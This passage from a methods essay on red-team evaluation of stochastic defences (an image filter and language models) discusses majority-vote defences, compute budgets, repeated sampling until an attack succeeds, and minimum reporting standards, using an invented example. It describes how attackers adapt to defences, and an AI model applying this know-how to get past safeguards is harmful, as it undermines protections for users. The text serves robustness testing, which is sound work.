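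The failure counts also help to assess another remedy, a majority vote over several draws. Most of the pictures that sometimes get through do so on fewer than half of their draws, so a vote would block them nearly every time. If the counts reflect failure probabilities of about 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%, a vote over 11 draws would raise the share of pictures blocked in all 100 submissions to about 79%. But these pictures were built to beat the filter without a vote, and an attacker who knew about the vote would build different ones. The site would need to test the vote against a new attack to find out how much of the gain remained.

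### What the full report costs

In the specimen, scoring is a small part of the computation, even though diffusion models are slow. The attack makes 200 × 20 = 4,000 draws for each picture and computes a gradient for every one. Scoring takes 100 draws each for the attacked and unaltered versions, or 200 in total, and no gradients.

| Part of the specimen test | Draws | Compared with the main attack |
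|---|---|---|
| Main attack, 500 pictures | 2,000,000, with gradients | 100% |
| Convergence check, 50 pictures | 800,000, with gradients | 40% |
| Attack on the fixed-draw version | 100,000, with gradients | 5% |
| Scoring attacked pictures | 50,000 | 2.5% |
| Scoring unaltered pictures | 50,000 | 2.5% |

The convergence check adds by far the most computation. Running it on a few inputs would be acceptable, since that is the minimum Carlini and colleagues ask for.

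The objection is stronger for language models. Some attacks use a fixed prompt that takes almost no work to build, so generating and judging responses accounts for most of the expense. With 500 requests, and 100 attacked responses and 100 plain ones for each, the tester needs 100,000 responses and as many judgments. The tester can save money by stopping sampling on a request after its first confirmed success and recording how many attempts it took. This still gives a success-versus-budget curve, but the curve is noisier and the full failure count for that request is lost. A judge's flag alone should not end the sampling, because if it is a false alarm, the tester won't find out whether a real success would have come later.

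A smaller minimum report would use ten new draws for each finished input and ten for its unaltered version. It would describe the attacker, the attack and the stopping rule, publish the failure counts, and give average and worst-of-10 accuracy with intervals. For a language model, people would also read the flagged responses to each request until they found one real success or had read them all. In the invented example, this report would show accuracy falling from 83.8% to 65.1%, and from 96.4% to 92.6% on unaltered pictures. It should not include any claim about 100 attempts without a forecast and its assumptions.

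Researchers who saved their attacked inputs can produce most of this for an old paper without rerunning the attack. If only a single-draw accuracy is available, a reader can still bound the expected worst-of-N accuracy. For the invented filter and ten attempts, the bounds are 17% and 84%, before allowing for sampling error.

If even the minimum takes too much compute, the tester should test fewer inputs before weakening the attack. Halving the test set widens the interval by about 40%, which the report can show. A weak attack makes the defence look better by an unknown amount, and the interval doesn't account for that error.
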